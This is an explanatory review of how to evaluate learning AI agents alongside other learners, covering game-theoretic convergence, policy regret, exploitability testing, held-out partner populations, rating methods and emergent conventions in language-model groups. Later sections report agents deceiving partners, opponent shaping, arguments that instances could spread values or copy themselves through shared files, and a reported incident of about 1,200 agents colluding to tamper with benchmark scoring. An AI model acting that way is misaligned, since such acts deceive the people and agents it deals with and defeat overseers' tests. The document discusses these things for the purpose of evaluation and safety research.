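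Agents with shared interests can still behave chaotically as they learn. In *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games*, Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2025) studied a large population choosing repeatedly between two options that get worse as more people choose them, such as two roads that get slower with traffic. They proved that the population's choices settle down if everyone learns slowly enough. If the two roads differ in speed and everyone learns fast enough, the choices become chaotic.

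The reason is that fast learners overshoot. If all drivers learn at the same rate a, the share x who take the first road becomes

x′ = x / (x + (1 − x)e^(a(x − b))),

where b is the share at equilibrium. Suppose b is 30% and 40% of drivers took the first road today. With a = 2, 35% will take it tomorrow, and the share will keep moving towards 30%. With a = 30, only 3% will take it tomorrow and 99% the day after.

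Bielawski and colleagues also proved that the long-run average share converges to b even under chaos, while the average total cost stays above its equilibrium level. For example, a share that alternated between 0% and 60% would average 30%, but in their cost model the drivers' total cost would be 43% higher than at a steady 30%. An evaluator who checked only the average use of each road would miss this increase.

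Some cycles are predictable. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (Biggar and Papadimitriou, 2026) gives an efficient test of whether learners will keep following a proposed cycle after a small disturbance. The result is the same whether the learners follow the replicator equation or a continuous form of fictitious play. The test requires the complete table of payoffs, and a firm would rarely know its suppliers' payoffs. With the complete table, an evaluator could test the agent at each stage of the cycle.

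### When learning does settle

Learners' average play can settle while their current policies keep changing. When Garrido-Merchán simulated fictitious play in matching pennies, both players kept switching between heads and tails, in longer and longer runs. After 20,000 rounds each had played heads 50.25% of the time, close to the equilibrium of 50%, but each player's choice was completely predictable in every round. A test measures the current policy, so its result lasts only if the policies themselves settle, which researchers call last-iterate convergence.

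A small change to the learning rule can determine whether agents that learn together settle at an equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán used an unbounded relative of matching pennies, in which the players choose numbers x and y and the first wins xy from the second. The equilibrium is at zero for both. When each player repeatedly took a small step in the direction that improved its own payoff, their distance from equilibrium grew from 1.41 to 3.83 in 200 steps. In the extragradient method, each player takes a trial step, finds the best direction from there, and then moves in that direction from its original position. This reduced the distance to 0.52. *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (2026) notes that extragradient and a related "optimistic" method achieve last-iterate convergence in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, while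 several versions of multiplicative weights do not.

Convergence is slower when each player observes only its own payoffs, as competing firms' agents usually would. *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics* (2026) presents a method for such players in zero-sum games. After T rounds, the error in their current policies is roughly proportional to T^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. With earlier methods, the error shrank as T^(−1/6) on average and T^(−1/8) with high probability, so halving it took 64 or 256 times as many rounds. *The Harder Path* (2026) distinguishes getting the policies in play to converge from an easier goal, in which the algorithm only has to report a good policy and may play others along the way. The easier goal is enough for a developer who wants to compute a policy and freeze it, but not for agents that go on learning in use.

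Outside zero-sum games, the best-known class in which learning settles is potential games, where a single quantity rises whenever any player improves its own payoff. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, also list two-player games in which one player has only two actions. They know of no learning rule with efficiently computable steps that reaches a Nash equilibrium in every game from every starting point. Rules that always reach one exist for almost all games, but the simplest of them moves straight towards an equilibrium that has to be computed beforehand, which is hard to do.

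*Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria* (Soleymani, Farina and colleagues, 2026) identifies an obstacle that more computing power cannot remove. The paper constructs a simple zero-sum game in which most of the local equilibria, points where no player can gain by a small change, form a closed loop. It proves that no continuous, deterministic learning rule for this game can both leave every equilibrium where it is and reliably draw all starting points towards the whole set of equilibria, much as a rubber sheet cannot be pushed onto its own rim without tearing. The proof does not cover rules that use randomness, make jumps or aim for one chosen equilibrium.

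Noise adds a further complication, because real agents learn from variable results. *Multi-agent learning under uncertainty* (Lotidis, Mertikopoulos and colleagues, 2025) shows that a common family of learning rules does not, in general, converge when noise persists. In strongly monotone games, where the players' combined adjustments pull firmly towards a single equilibrium, the learners may keep moving away from it, but they always return and spend most of their time nearby. An evaluator could then describe their usual behaviour by testing at many different times, though this may fail in other games.

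Agents can also settle on a poor outcome. In one of Garrido-Merchán's examples, two agents with the same payoffs each choose among three actions. They each earn 10 if both choose the first, 6 if both choose the second, and 4 if both choose the third. If one chooses the first and the other the second, they each lose 20, and any other mismatch earns nothing. Against a partner who is still trying actions at random, the first action loses 3.33 on average, the second loses 4.67, and the third earns 1.33. Two agents that learn independently therefore tend to settle on the third action and earn 4 instead of 10. An agent that scored 10 in a test with a fully trained partner would lose 3.33 a round, on average, if that partner were replaced by one that had just started to learn, so the old test result would no longer apply.

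## How should agents be scored when the other agents are learning too?

Ranking two agents by their average score against today's partners can give an order that reverses once the partners learn. The repeated prisoner's dilemma again provides an example. In each round, both players get 3 points if they both cooperate and 1 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose nine of an agent's ten partners always cooperate and the tenth always defects. An agent that always defects then averages 4.6 points a round, and one that always cooperates averages 2.7. If all ten partners switch to tit-for-tat, the defector's average falls to about 1 and the cooperator's rises to 3. If they all learn to always defect instead, the cooperator's average falls to 0.

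The first two averages were both correct for the partners present at the time. To judge an agent that will meet other partners, an evaluator has to decide which partners matter and what would count as a good result against each.

### Rationality and convergence

Bowling and Veloso's *Rational and Convergent Learning in Stochastic Games* (2001) gave an early answer by proposing two properties that an agent learning among other learners should have. A rational agent settles on a best response, the policy that earns the most against the others, whenever their policies settle. A convergent agent always settles on a fixed policy. Their *Multiagent learning using a variable learning rate* (2002) showed that several earlier algorithms lacked one property or the other. Their own algorithm learns quickly while losing and slowly while winning, and they proved that it converges in a restricted class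 of games when playing against a copy of itself. Conitzer and Sandholm's *AWESOME* extended the result to all finite repeated games, with an algorithm that learns a best response to fixed opponents and converges against copies of itself.

These proofs of convergence cover only play against copies because convergence and rationality conflict in general. In matching pennies, for example, an opponent could change its policy every time the learner seems to have settled. To converge, the learner must eventually stop responding to these changes. If the opponent then settles too, the learner may be stuck with a losing policy, so it isn't rational.

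Powers and Shoham, in *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, object that both properties concern an agent's moves rather than its payoff. Their examples include the game of chicken, where each player dares or yields. Both get nothing if both dare and 2 if both yield, but if only one dares, that player gets 4 and the other gets 1. Two players who take turns to dare average 2.5 a round, whereas two copies of a policy with fixed probabilities can average at most 2.08. Yet taking turns fails the convergence test because each move depends on the last. The two properties also hold only in the limit, so an agent could satisfy them and still do badly for its first million invoices.

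### A target class, copies and everyone else

Powers and Shoham replaced these properties with three criteria for an agent's average payoff. After a limited number of rounds, and with high probability, the average must come within a small margin ε of a benchmark:

- Targeted optimality: against any opponent in a class chosen beforehand, the benchmark is the payoff of the best response to that opponent.
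- Compatibility: against a copy of itself, the benchmark is a Nash equilibrium payoff. Equilibria that another equilibrium improves on for one player, at no cost to the other, don't count. The agent must earn at least the lowest payoff it would get in any of the rest.
- Safety: against anyone at all, the benchmark is the most the agent could guarantee itself if the opponent did everything possible to hold its payoff down.

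Their algorithm meets these criteria when the target class is opponents with fixed policies. The number of rounds it needs grows with 1/ε³, so halving the margin ε takes eight times as many rounds.

The choice of target class matters a great deal. If the target class contains only fixed policies, an agent that always defects satisfies all three criteria in the prisoner's dilemma. Defection is the best response to every fixed policy and guarantees a payoff of at least 1 a round, which is also the benchmark for play against copies. Two tit-for-tat players, by comparison, would earn 3 each a round.

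Widening the class of opponents can make targeted optimality impossible. Suppose the class contains one opponent that always cooperates and another, grim trigger, that cooperates until the first defection and then defects forever. The best response to the first is to defect, which earns 5 a round, and to the second it is to cooperate, which earns 3. The agent can't tell the two apart until it defects, and by then it has lost the chance to earn 3 a round against grim trigger.

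Targeted optimality also favours agents that give in to bullies. In the game of chicken, the best response to an opponent that always dares is to yield, and Powers and Shoham report that their algorithm does this. If the invoice assistant yields to every supplier's agent that refuses to negotiate, suppliers' agents will learn to refuse.

Playing safely can conflict with exploiting a weak opponent. Random play in rock–paper–scissors, as in matching pennies, is safe but can't profit from an opponent who always plays rock. To do better, an agent has to become predictable for a while, and a clever opponent may have played rock to make it do so. Powers and Shoham's algorithm switches to the guaranteed policy when its average payoff falls too low. That works for small losses that later rounds can make up, but it is little use if the first loss is a large payment to a fraudster. For irreversible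 harm, an evaluator therefore needs a limit on the loss from any single event as well as on the average.

### External regret and policy regret

Another way to score an agent is to ask how much better it could have done. Let aₜ be the agent's action in round t, bₜ the opponent's, and u the agent's payoff. External regret compares the agent's total with that of the best single action, assuming that the opponent would have made exactly the same moves:

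external regret = maxₐ Σ u(a, bₜ) − Σ u(aₜ, bₜ).

*Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (2012) introduced policy regret because this assumption makes little sense when the opponent responds to what the agent does. Write bₜ(a) for the move the opponent would have made in round t if the agent had played a from the start. Then

policy regret = maxₐ Σ u(a, bₜ(a)) − Σ u(aₜ, bₜ).

An agent that always defects against tit-for-tat for 100 rounds earns 5 points in the first round, when tit-for-tat cooperates, and 1 point in each of the other 99, when tit-for-tat defects, for a total of 104. Against those same moves by tit-for-tat, cooperating throughout would have earned only 3, so the agent has no external regret. But if the agent had cooperated throughout, tit-for-tat would have cooperated too, and the agent would have earned 300.

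| Policy against tit-for-tat | Points in 100 rounds | External regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 104 | 0 | 196 |
| Always cooperate | 300 | 200 | 0 |

By external regret the worse policy looks perfect, and the better one appears to have wasted 2 points a round.

Arora, Dinitz and colleagues proved in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) that this clash can be unavoidable. Their example is an environment that gives a reward of ½ for repeating an action, 1 for switching after two identical actions, and 0 after two different actions. Always repeating one action gives the highest total reward, but switching always seems to give more. Every sequence of actions with low external regret has high policy regret, and vice versa. The clash disappears when both players use certain common learning rules with low external regret, such as multiplicative weights, because a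 few unusual moves hardly change what such a learner does next. It is therefore most serious with partners that react sharply to recent behaviour.

An evaluator can calculate external regret from a log, but measuring policy regret requires a new run with a fresh copy of the partner. The supplier's agent, for example, learned to send delivery notes only half the time because the firm paid anyway. Replaying the log with a stricter assistant would leave half the invoices unpaid, which makes strictness look like a mistake. In a new run with the stricter assistant, the supplier's agent might learn to send the note every time.

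The new run has to be long enough for the partner's behaviour to adjust. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) considers opponents whose behaviour depends only on the agent's last m policies. Once the agent has kept one policy for m episodes, the opponent's response stops changing, and the evaluator can measure the long-term result. If the opponent has unlimited memory, its response may never settle, and no algorithm can guarantee low policy regret against every such opponent, because an early move can do permanent damage. For example, one early defection against grim trigger loses the agent 2 points in every later round.

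The formula above also compares the agent only with constant actions. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, allow comparisons with strategies that respond to earlier play and may change over time. By their measure, two tit-for-tat players have low regret. Keeping regret low in general still requires limits on how much both sides remember and on how fast the comparison strategy changes.

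### Training an opponent to find the worst case

Exploitability measures how badly an agent does against its worst opponent. For a two-player zero-sum game, write v* for the payoff the agent would be sure of if it played perfectly, and b(π) for the opponent policy that does most damage to its actual policy π. The agent's shortfall is

v* − v(π, b(π)).

Adding the shortfalls for the two seats gives a measure called NashConv, and exploitability is half of that.

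*Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) shows how far an agent's worst-case result can differ from an ordinary match result. An agent trained with a standard reinforcement-learning method to play Leduc poker, a miniature version of the game, lost an average of 0.72 a game to a strong player close to equilibrium. Its NashConv was 4.78, which means that an ideal opponent would win about 2.39 a game from it. Random play had a NashConv of 4.74, so the trained agent was slightly worse than random play in the worst case. The strong player won less than an ideal opponent would because it played soundly without targeting this agent's particular weaknesses.

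An agent's exploitability is how much it would lose to an ideal opponent, but finding that opponent exactly is impossible in large games. Timbers and colleagues estimate exploitability by freezing the agent and training another to beat it. In Leduc poker, their trained opponent achieved 93% of the true value. The estimate is always a lower bound, since a better opponent may exist. They also suggest recording how much training the opponent needed, because a chess program that loses to one obscure line of play has the same exploitability as one that always resigns, even though learning to beat it is much harder.

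Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, ran this kind of test on language models. In their game, two agents talk and then propose how to divide some coins. Each holds a private rock, paper or scissors hand, and the winning hand makes coins ten times as valuable to its holder. They froze GPT-OSS-120B, set to low reasoning effort, and trained a much smaller 7-billion-parameter model against it. After about 50 training steps, the small model began to exploit the large one. For example, it claimed that scissors beat rock, and the large model accepted the unfair split that followed. A test with untrained partners would have missed this weakness.

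In a safety test, the trained opponent should be rewarded for causing the harm itself. For example, a firm could train a simulated supplier to obtain payments that the assistant should refuse, then report how many it obtained and how much training it needed.

### Partners from other training runs

Whereas self-play uses copies from one training run, cross-play pairs agents from different runs, which may have learned different habits.

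Piche and colleagues trained cooperative agents on the sum of both players' rewards and selfish agents on each player's own reward. In self-play, the cooperative agents earned 49.9 a round, almost the maximum, and the selfish agents earned only 27.5. The ranking reversed when the two groups played each other, with the cooperative agents earning 17.5 and the selfish agents 50.6.

A third group learned with Advantage Alignment, a method that accounts for how an agent's actions affect its partner's later behaviour. These agents earned 41.6 with each other and 26.2 against the selfish ones, so they gave up some of the gains from cooperation but were much harder to exploit. When the researchers froze one and trained a new opponent against it, the opponent learned to cooperate.

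Two of the eight Advantage Alignment runs ended in greedy behaviour, so one run is a poor guide to the method. The researchers also paired agents only by run number, so each Advantage Alignment agent met itself but never an agent from another run of the method. An evaluator should also pair agents from different runs, since they may cooperate equally well within their own runs but follow different conventions and fail when paired.

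### Held-out populations

*Melting Pot*, a test suite from DeepMind, evaluates agents with unfamiliar partners, much as machine-learning researchers evaluate image classifiers on unseen images. Developers can train their agents in a game's world for as long as they like, but not with the background population, a set of agents reserved for testing (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021, *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*). The suite began with more than 80 such tests.

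The agents under test outnumber the unfamiliar ones in resident mode and are the minority in visitor mode. A manufacturer of self-driving cars would need to test in both modes, because its cars might be common on one road and rare on another. A third mode, universalization, fills every place with copies of one agent, which can reveal agents that do well only when others take a different role.

In two of the games, agents trained to maximise the group's reward scored about as well in training as agents trained on their own reward. With unfamiliar partners, the group-reward agents scored closer to random play. They had practised only with cooperators, so defectors could exploit them. But in a game where players must clean a shared river, only group-reward agents learned to do much better than chance.

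Leibo and colleagues also measured the background population's reward, which was higher on average alongside the group-reward agents. A safety evaluator should record how an agent affects others too, since an assistant could raise its own score by cheating suppliers.

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) applied the same approach to language-model agents in a contest with 25 teams. Each team wrote software around the same model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and tested it in public scenarios such as haggling over prices or organising a strike. The organisers then tested the agents in 14 new scenarios with unseen partners, and held a further round in which the best entries met one another. The average agent scored 0.426 on a scale from 0 (the worst possible result) to 1 (the best).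 Several participants said that their agents had done markedly better in the public scenarios, which suggests overfitting. The model is small by current standards, so the score is weak evidence about newer ones, but the gap between public and unseen scenarios is a reason to keep some partners secret.

### When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A

With many agents and many partners, it is tempting to reduce the results to one rating. The Elo system, which comes from chess, gives each player i a number rᵢ and predicts that i beats j with probability

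1 / (1 + 10^((rⱼ − rᵢ)/400)).

If agent A usually beats agent B, A needs the higher rating. If B also usually beats C, and C usually beats A, each of the three needs a higher rating than the next, which is impossible. When the stronger agent in each pairing wins 70% of the time, the best fit gives all three the same rating and wrongly predicts 50% for every match.

*Alpha-Kitten* (Ananda Kumar, 2026) reports a tournament of 50 agents trained to play the card game Exploding Kittens. In 15% of the trios drawn from the top 20, the agents beat one another in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Some of these circles may be due to chance, because many matches were close. But in 26 of the 190 pairings among the top 20, the lower-rated agent was clearly ahead over 500 games, and only about five such results would be expected by chance. The agent that won the most games ranked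 eighth by number of opponents beaten, because it beat weak opponents by wide margins and lost narrowly to several strong ones.

Nash averaging, which Balduzzi and colleagues proposed in 2018, weights the opponents before averaging. Imagine a game in which two managers each choose an agent to send into a match, and let Mᵢⱼ be agent i's margin over agent j. This game has an equilibrium in which the managers choose agent j with probability pⱼ. If there are several, the method takes the most even one. Agent i's score is then

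Σⱼ pⱼ Mᵢⱼ.

Nash averaging gives each agent in the 70% circle a weight of one third and a score of zero. Adding an exact copy of B raises A's ordinary average win rate from 50% to 56.7%, because A has one more easy opponent, and lowers C's to 43.3%. Under Nash averaging, the two copies of B share a weight of one third and every score stays at zero. A developer therefore can't improve an agent's rating by entering duplicates of an opponent it beats.

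Alpha-rank, a 2019 method from DeepMind, models a population in which everyone uses the same agent. Now and then a different agent appears, and it tends to take over if it does better against the current one. The method ranks agents by the share of time the population spends using each one in the long run. In the circle, C replaces A, B replaces C and A replaces B, so each gets a third of the time. The method also works for games with more than two players or with different roles. But it is sensitive to duplicates. With a second copy of B and strong selection, A's share rises to 40% and C's falls to 20%, so an evaluator should remove near-copies before ranking.

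Neither method estimates how much harm an agent does in use. Both give almost no weight to an agent that loses to all the others, yet a firm's assistant may deal mostly with weak partners and could treat them badly. Both also rely on a table of results from one date, which becomes outdated as the agents learn.

### A test plan with four kinds of partner

A strong result with one set of partners may not carry over to another. Ananda Kumar's three agents that had practised most against fixed outside opponents finished 16th, 17th and 20th among the 20 finalists, but beat two language models more often than any other finalist did. Across all 20, rank within the group was almost unrelated to success against the language models (a correlation of −0.12). The cause is uncertain because all the training runs used one random seed. Evaluators should still report results for each kind of partner separately,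 since averaging the two sets here would have hidden the difference.

| Partners | How to run the test | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Give every snapshot the same frozen partners | Distance from the best known response |
| Learning | Start from identical copies of a partner and let them learn | Results by period, and policy regret |
| Unfamiliar | Use partners that the developer has never seen | Drop from the score with familiar partners |
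| Adversarial | Train partners to cause a specified harm | Worst harm found, and the training it took |

Each row needs results from several dates. The firm might test its invoice assistant at release and again after 1,000, 4,000 and 10,000 invoices, each time recording wrong payments, suppliers' losses and the firm's own costs. The report should include results for the worst period as well as the average.

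To find out which side's learning caused a change, the evaluator can freeze one side at a time. If a frozen assistant does worse as its partners learn, their learning caused the decline. Any change that appears when only the assistant learns comes from the assistant. A third run, in which both learn, shows whether they make each other worse. To measure policy regret, the evaluator repeats the run with a different assistant policy and a fresh copy of the same partner.

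Evaluators should replace unfamiliar partners, like unseen probes, with new ones from the same reserve once the developer has seen the results or the assistant has learned from the encounters. They should keep some of the old partners for comparison.

Adversarial partners also go out of date, because one trained against January's assistant may not find the weaknesses of June's. *Beyond Reasoning (2025)* describes training new opponents against successive checkpoints of an agent that plays liar's poker. These opponents won about 1 point a round from a checkpoint with 10,000 steps of training, and less from later ones. For a deployed assistant, the evaluator should run the old adversaries alongside the new ones, in case a fault that the developer had repaired comes back.

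Freezing the assistant makes the adversary easier to train, but the test then can't include attacks on how the assistant learns. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) found that one language-model agent could steer how another learned, towards either exploitation or cooperation. The experiments used a model with 2 billion parameters and games with two actions per player, so it is unclear how easily this would work on a commercial assistant. To test for it, an evaluator would let a copy of the assistant keep learning during the attack, then measure how that copy treats honest suppliers.

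## Do tests of single language-model agents predict how a group of them will behave?

A group of agents can settle on behaviour that single-agent tests did not predict, even if every agent passed those tests. Suppose the invoice assistants of 24 firms have to agree on one of two date formats. Tested alone, each assistant picks each format about half the time. If almost every such group settles on the same format, the assistants have a bias that appears only in groups, and the single-agent tests did not detect it. Date formats hardly matter, but assistants could settle in the same way on whether to check a supplier's new bank details.

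### The naming game

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) found a bias of this kind in the naming game, a standard model of how conventions form. At each step, a program picks two of 24 agents at random, and each chooses a letter from a list of ten. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent sees only its own last five interactions, and its instructions don't mention a group.

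All four models formed group-wide conventions, and three of the models did so within 15 rounds (a round has as many interactions as the group has agents). In further runs, groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement.

The researchers reduced the choice to two letters, Q and M, to look for bias. They also measured how many committed agents, which always use the same letter, it takes to overturn a convention of using the other.

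| Model | Single agents choosing M | Groups settling on M | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48.7% | 40 of 40 | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 50.8% | 40 of 40 | 10 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
| Llama 2 70B | 50.1% | 36 of 40 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

No model showed a statistically significant preference when its agents' memories were empty, but all 80 groups of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 agents settled on M. Claude's groups split 26 to 14, which is weaker evidence because fair coin tosses would give a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time.

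The bias comes from how agents respond to a mixed history. If a Llama 3.1 agent played M when its partner played Q, then Q when its partner played M, it chooses M next 85% of the time. With the letters swapped throughout, it chooses Q only 45% of the time. Agents have these histories only after they have played, so a test of an agent's first move can't reveal the difference.

The share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention ranged from 2% to 67%, compared with about 25% in a similar experiment with people. Llama 3.1 groups that began with everyone using Q switched to M without any committed agents. These thresholds are rough, since one agent is 4% of a group of 24 and each figure comes from ten runs, or three for Llama 3.

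### Predicting a group from one agent's responses

A more thorough single-agent test can predict how the group behaves in this game. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) gave agents two words to choose from and a memory of five interactions, which allows 1,365 memory states. They measured how likely an agent was to choose each word in every state, then used these probabilities to simulate groups without running the model again. The simulations closely matched groups of live models.

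For a very large group, let xₖ be the share of agents in memory state k, and let Pₖ(i, j) be the probability that an agent in state i moves to state k after meeting one in state j. Then

dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ Pₖ(i, j).

The first term counts the agents that leave state k and the second counts those that enter it. Every Pₖ(i, j) comes from tests of a single agent.

The outcome of these simulations also depended on group size, so a test of a small group can mislead a firm about how a large one will behave. When choosing between "straight" and "gay", a single Llama 3.1 agent preferred "straight", but groups of six or more tended towards "gay". As groups grew, one word won more often, until it won every time. This took only two agents for one combination of model and word pair, and about 10,000 for another.

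The method soon becomes impractical. Using ten names instead of two raises the number of memory states to about ten billion, and an invoice assistant's memory can hold any text. For such agents, an evaluator can only sample memory states or test the group directly.

### Conventions recalled from training data

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the agents may be reproducing experiments described in their training data. They showed the game's rules to 14 models, and most of the models' answers correctly identified a coordination game and gave repeating a successful choice as the best strategy.

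Flint Ashery and colleagues point out in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that the models they questioned answered as if they had a single partner. If agents stuck to their first successful letter, different pairs would keep different letters and the group would never agree. Recall of training data also doesn't explain why Llama 3.1 groups abandon an established convention. These are good reasons to think that interaction shapes the result, but agents that recognise a textbook game might still behave differently in unfamiliar work.

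Details of the test can also affect whether agents agree and how quickly. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) ran the game with 12 small open-weight models, and ten formed conventions. At first every agent saw the names in the same order, and six models agreed as early as the test could detect. When each agent got its own order, seven of the eight models retested still agreed every time, but most took 1.5 to 2.6 times as long. For another model, Phi-3, presenting the agent's persona as a table instead of a sentence cut the share of runs that formed a convention from 90% to zero.

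Bin Tareaf could estimate a tipping point for seven models. None of the seven estimates fell in the human range of 21–25%, though the study tested only a few minority sizes. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a group of agents will resist a minority as well as a group of people would.

### Who meets whom

In the experiments so far, any agent could meet any other. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) simulates networks in which agents meet only certain partners. It reuses the probabilities that Flint and colleagues had measured instead of running live models.

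The network usually changed how fast a group agreed but not what it agreed on. In 40 of 42 combinations of model and word pair, the same word won most runs on every network. One exception was GPT-4o choosing between "she" and "he". Groups of 10,000 always settled on "she" when any agent could meet any other, but 95% of groups settled on "he" when each agent had four fixed partners.

Position mattered much more for committed agents. On a network where a few agents, called hubs, have many links, the median share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention was 16% when they were placed at random, 3% when they were placed at the hubs, and 35% when they were the agents with the fewest links.

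A rough calculation suggests this may be because the effect of committed agents depends on their share of the places in all interactions. An agent with k links takes part in an average of 2k/8.64 interactions per round, where 8.64 is the network's average number of links per agent. That is about 23 interactions for an agent with 100 links and about one for an agent with four. Based on the published distribution of links, the best-connected 3% of agents, a random 16% and the least-connected 35% each fill about 16% of the places. On a second network with fewer large hubs, the share is about 13% for all three placements. However, thresholds for individual models and word pairs vary widely.

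Limiting which agents can meet can make a convention easier or harder to overturn, depending on the model, so a test in which any agent can meet any other does not always give the worst or the best case. For Phi-4, the median share of committed agents needed to overturn the stronger convention was 29% when any agent could meet any other and 13% when each agent had four partners. For Llama 3.1, limiting each agent to four partners raised the share from 24% to 31%.

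### Cooperation across generations

The make-up of a group can also change as new agents replace old ones. Vallinder and Hughes (2024) studied this in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, using the donor game. Twelve agents start with 10 units each. In each of 12 rounds, a donor decides how much to give a partner, who receives twice that amount. Donors see some of what the partner and the partner's earlier partners gave, so agents known for giving generously may receive more. After the last round, the six richest agents survive, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own.

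Over ten generations, average wealth rose in groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents, changed little with Gemini 1.5 Flash and fell with GPT-4o. But only three of the five Claude groups learned to cooperate. Average donations in the first generation were 50%, 53% and 54% in those three groups, and 44% and 47% in the two that failed. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that groups need to start above some threshold of generosity to learn to cooperate. Five runs are too few to establish a threshold, but their results varied enough that a single run would have been a poor guide to this model.

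New Claude agents were often more generous than the surviving agents whose strategies they had read. Cooperation may therefore have risen partly because Claude tends to make strategies more generous when it rewrites them, regardless of which agents survive.

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) added a control for this effect in a different task. Twenty agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 did arithmetic for 25 rounds and differed only in their standing instructions. Agents that went bankrupt were replaced by new ones with rewritten copies of a successful agent's instructions. One market fined wrong answers and another charged for each token of output. The control removed and copied agents at random.

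When agents were fined for errors, their average accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. When they were charged for tokens, it fell from 37% to 10%, even though nobody had rewarded inaccuracy, because agents that wrote less also calculated less carefully. In the control, accuracy rose from 38% to 67%, which could be chance over ten runs. If it wasn't, rewriting alone could explain about half of the gain in the market with fines.

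The change in this experiment came entirely from which agents were copied, because the agents had no memory, received no feedback and didn't know the payment rules. In eight of the ten runs with token charges, all the final agents descended from a single founder. A firm that keeps copying the instructions of its cheapest assistants could get the same result, even if every assistant it tested at the start was accurate.

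### Spread through shared memories, files and updates

Agents in use at the same time can also pass what they learn to one another. If one invoice assistant concludes that a certain supplier never needs checking, that conclusion can reach the others through a shared memory, an instruction file they all load, or a common model the developer trains on their work.

The 2026 post *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* draws on an argument by Alex Mallen to predict that values could spread along the same routes. Some instance may come to value long-term influence, perhaps through a flaw in how it learned. It would then have a reason to make later instances share that value, whereas an instance that cares only about its current task would have no such reason. Values of this kind should therefore become more common over time. Mallen also argues that most of them are dangerous.

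A value may not spread even if the agents that hold it are motivated to spread it. Let R be the average number of other instances that each instance holding the value causes to adopt it. Starting from ten instances, the twentieth step of transmission adds about 67 new ones if R is 1.1 and about one if R is 0.9. The motive may raise R, but R also depends on whether the memory system keeps the note and whether other agents retrieve it and act on it.

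Another objection is that if the system keeps notes because they help with tasks, a useful shortcut could spread faster than any value, as brevity did in Pilgrim and colleagues' market without any agent intending it. An agent could also try to influence later versions because of a harmless value, such as wanting them to keep refusing fraudulent invoices. Finally, people can read and delete text, although they might miss a carefully worded note.

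According to the post, shared memories that people can't read are the greater danger, but text carries a risk of its own. If everything an agent has learned is in ordinary files, the agent could copy those files to start another agent like itself without stealing the model's weights.

### Evidence from outside the laboratory

In the cases observed so far, AI personas have depended on people to spread. The same post cites Adele Lopez's account of "spiral personas", which persuaded chatbot users to share prompts that would bring up the same persona in other chats. This shows that text can carry a persona from one instance to another, but not how fast a persona would spread without people, who choose what to copy and may pass on whatever they find moving or strange.

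*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites observational studies of Chirper.ai, a social network of language-model agents. These studies reported social influence and homophily, the tendency of similar agents to connect, among about 32,000 agents. But people still instruct these agents, and two agents may post alike because their owners gave them similar instructions. To measure influence between agents, researchers would need a record of what people told them to do, and ideally would randomly choose which posts each agent sees.

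Passaro and colleagues cite an investigation of a more direct example of agents acting together. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and worked together to tamper with the scoring of a benchmark they were taking. This led to a successful cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Agents can therefore coordinate on harmful work outside a game. To find out how much the group contributed, an evaluator would have to give the same task to agents that can't communicate.

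### Claims of drift in long runs

Some researchers use "agent drift" to mean a gradual decline in long exchanges between agents, for example when they lose track of their original instructions. The experiments above provide little evidence about it. Passaro and colleagues ran their simulations for up to 100,000 rounds, but each simulated agent used fixed probabilities and remembered only five interactions. The experiments with live models were much shorter, with 25 rounds in Pilgrim and colleagues' market and 12 per generation in the donor game.

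Hafez, Nazeri and Wei (2026), in *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops*, propose a way to measure one form of drift from message logs. Let S be one side's previous message, A the reply to it, and S′ that side's next message. Their measure is

ε = 1 − H(S′ | S, A) / H(S′ | S),

where H is the remaining uncertainty about S′, in bits. If S alone leaves two bits of uncertainty and knowing A as well reduces this to 1.5, ε is 0.25. A fall in ε over time would suggest that the two sides are paying less attention to each other.

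The measure fell by 87–92% when Hafez and colleagues replaced replies with ones from other turns, so it responds to whether messages belong together. But most of their data were conversations between people, and only eight dialogues, of 25 turns each, were between language models. They also did not test whether the measure can detect a known fault. Agents can follow each other closely while doing the wrong task.

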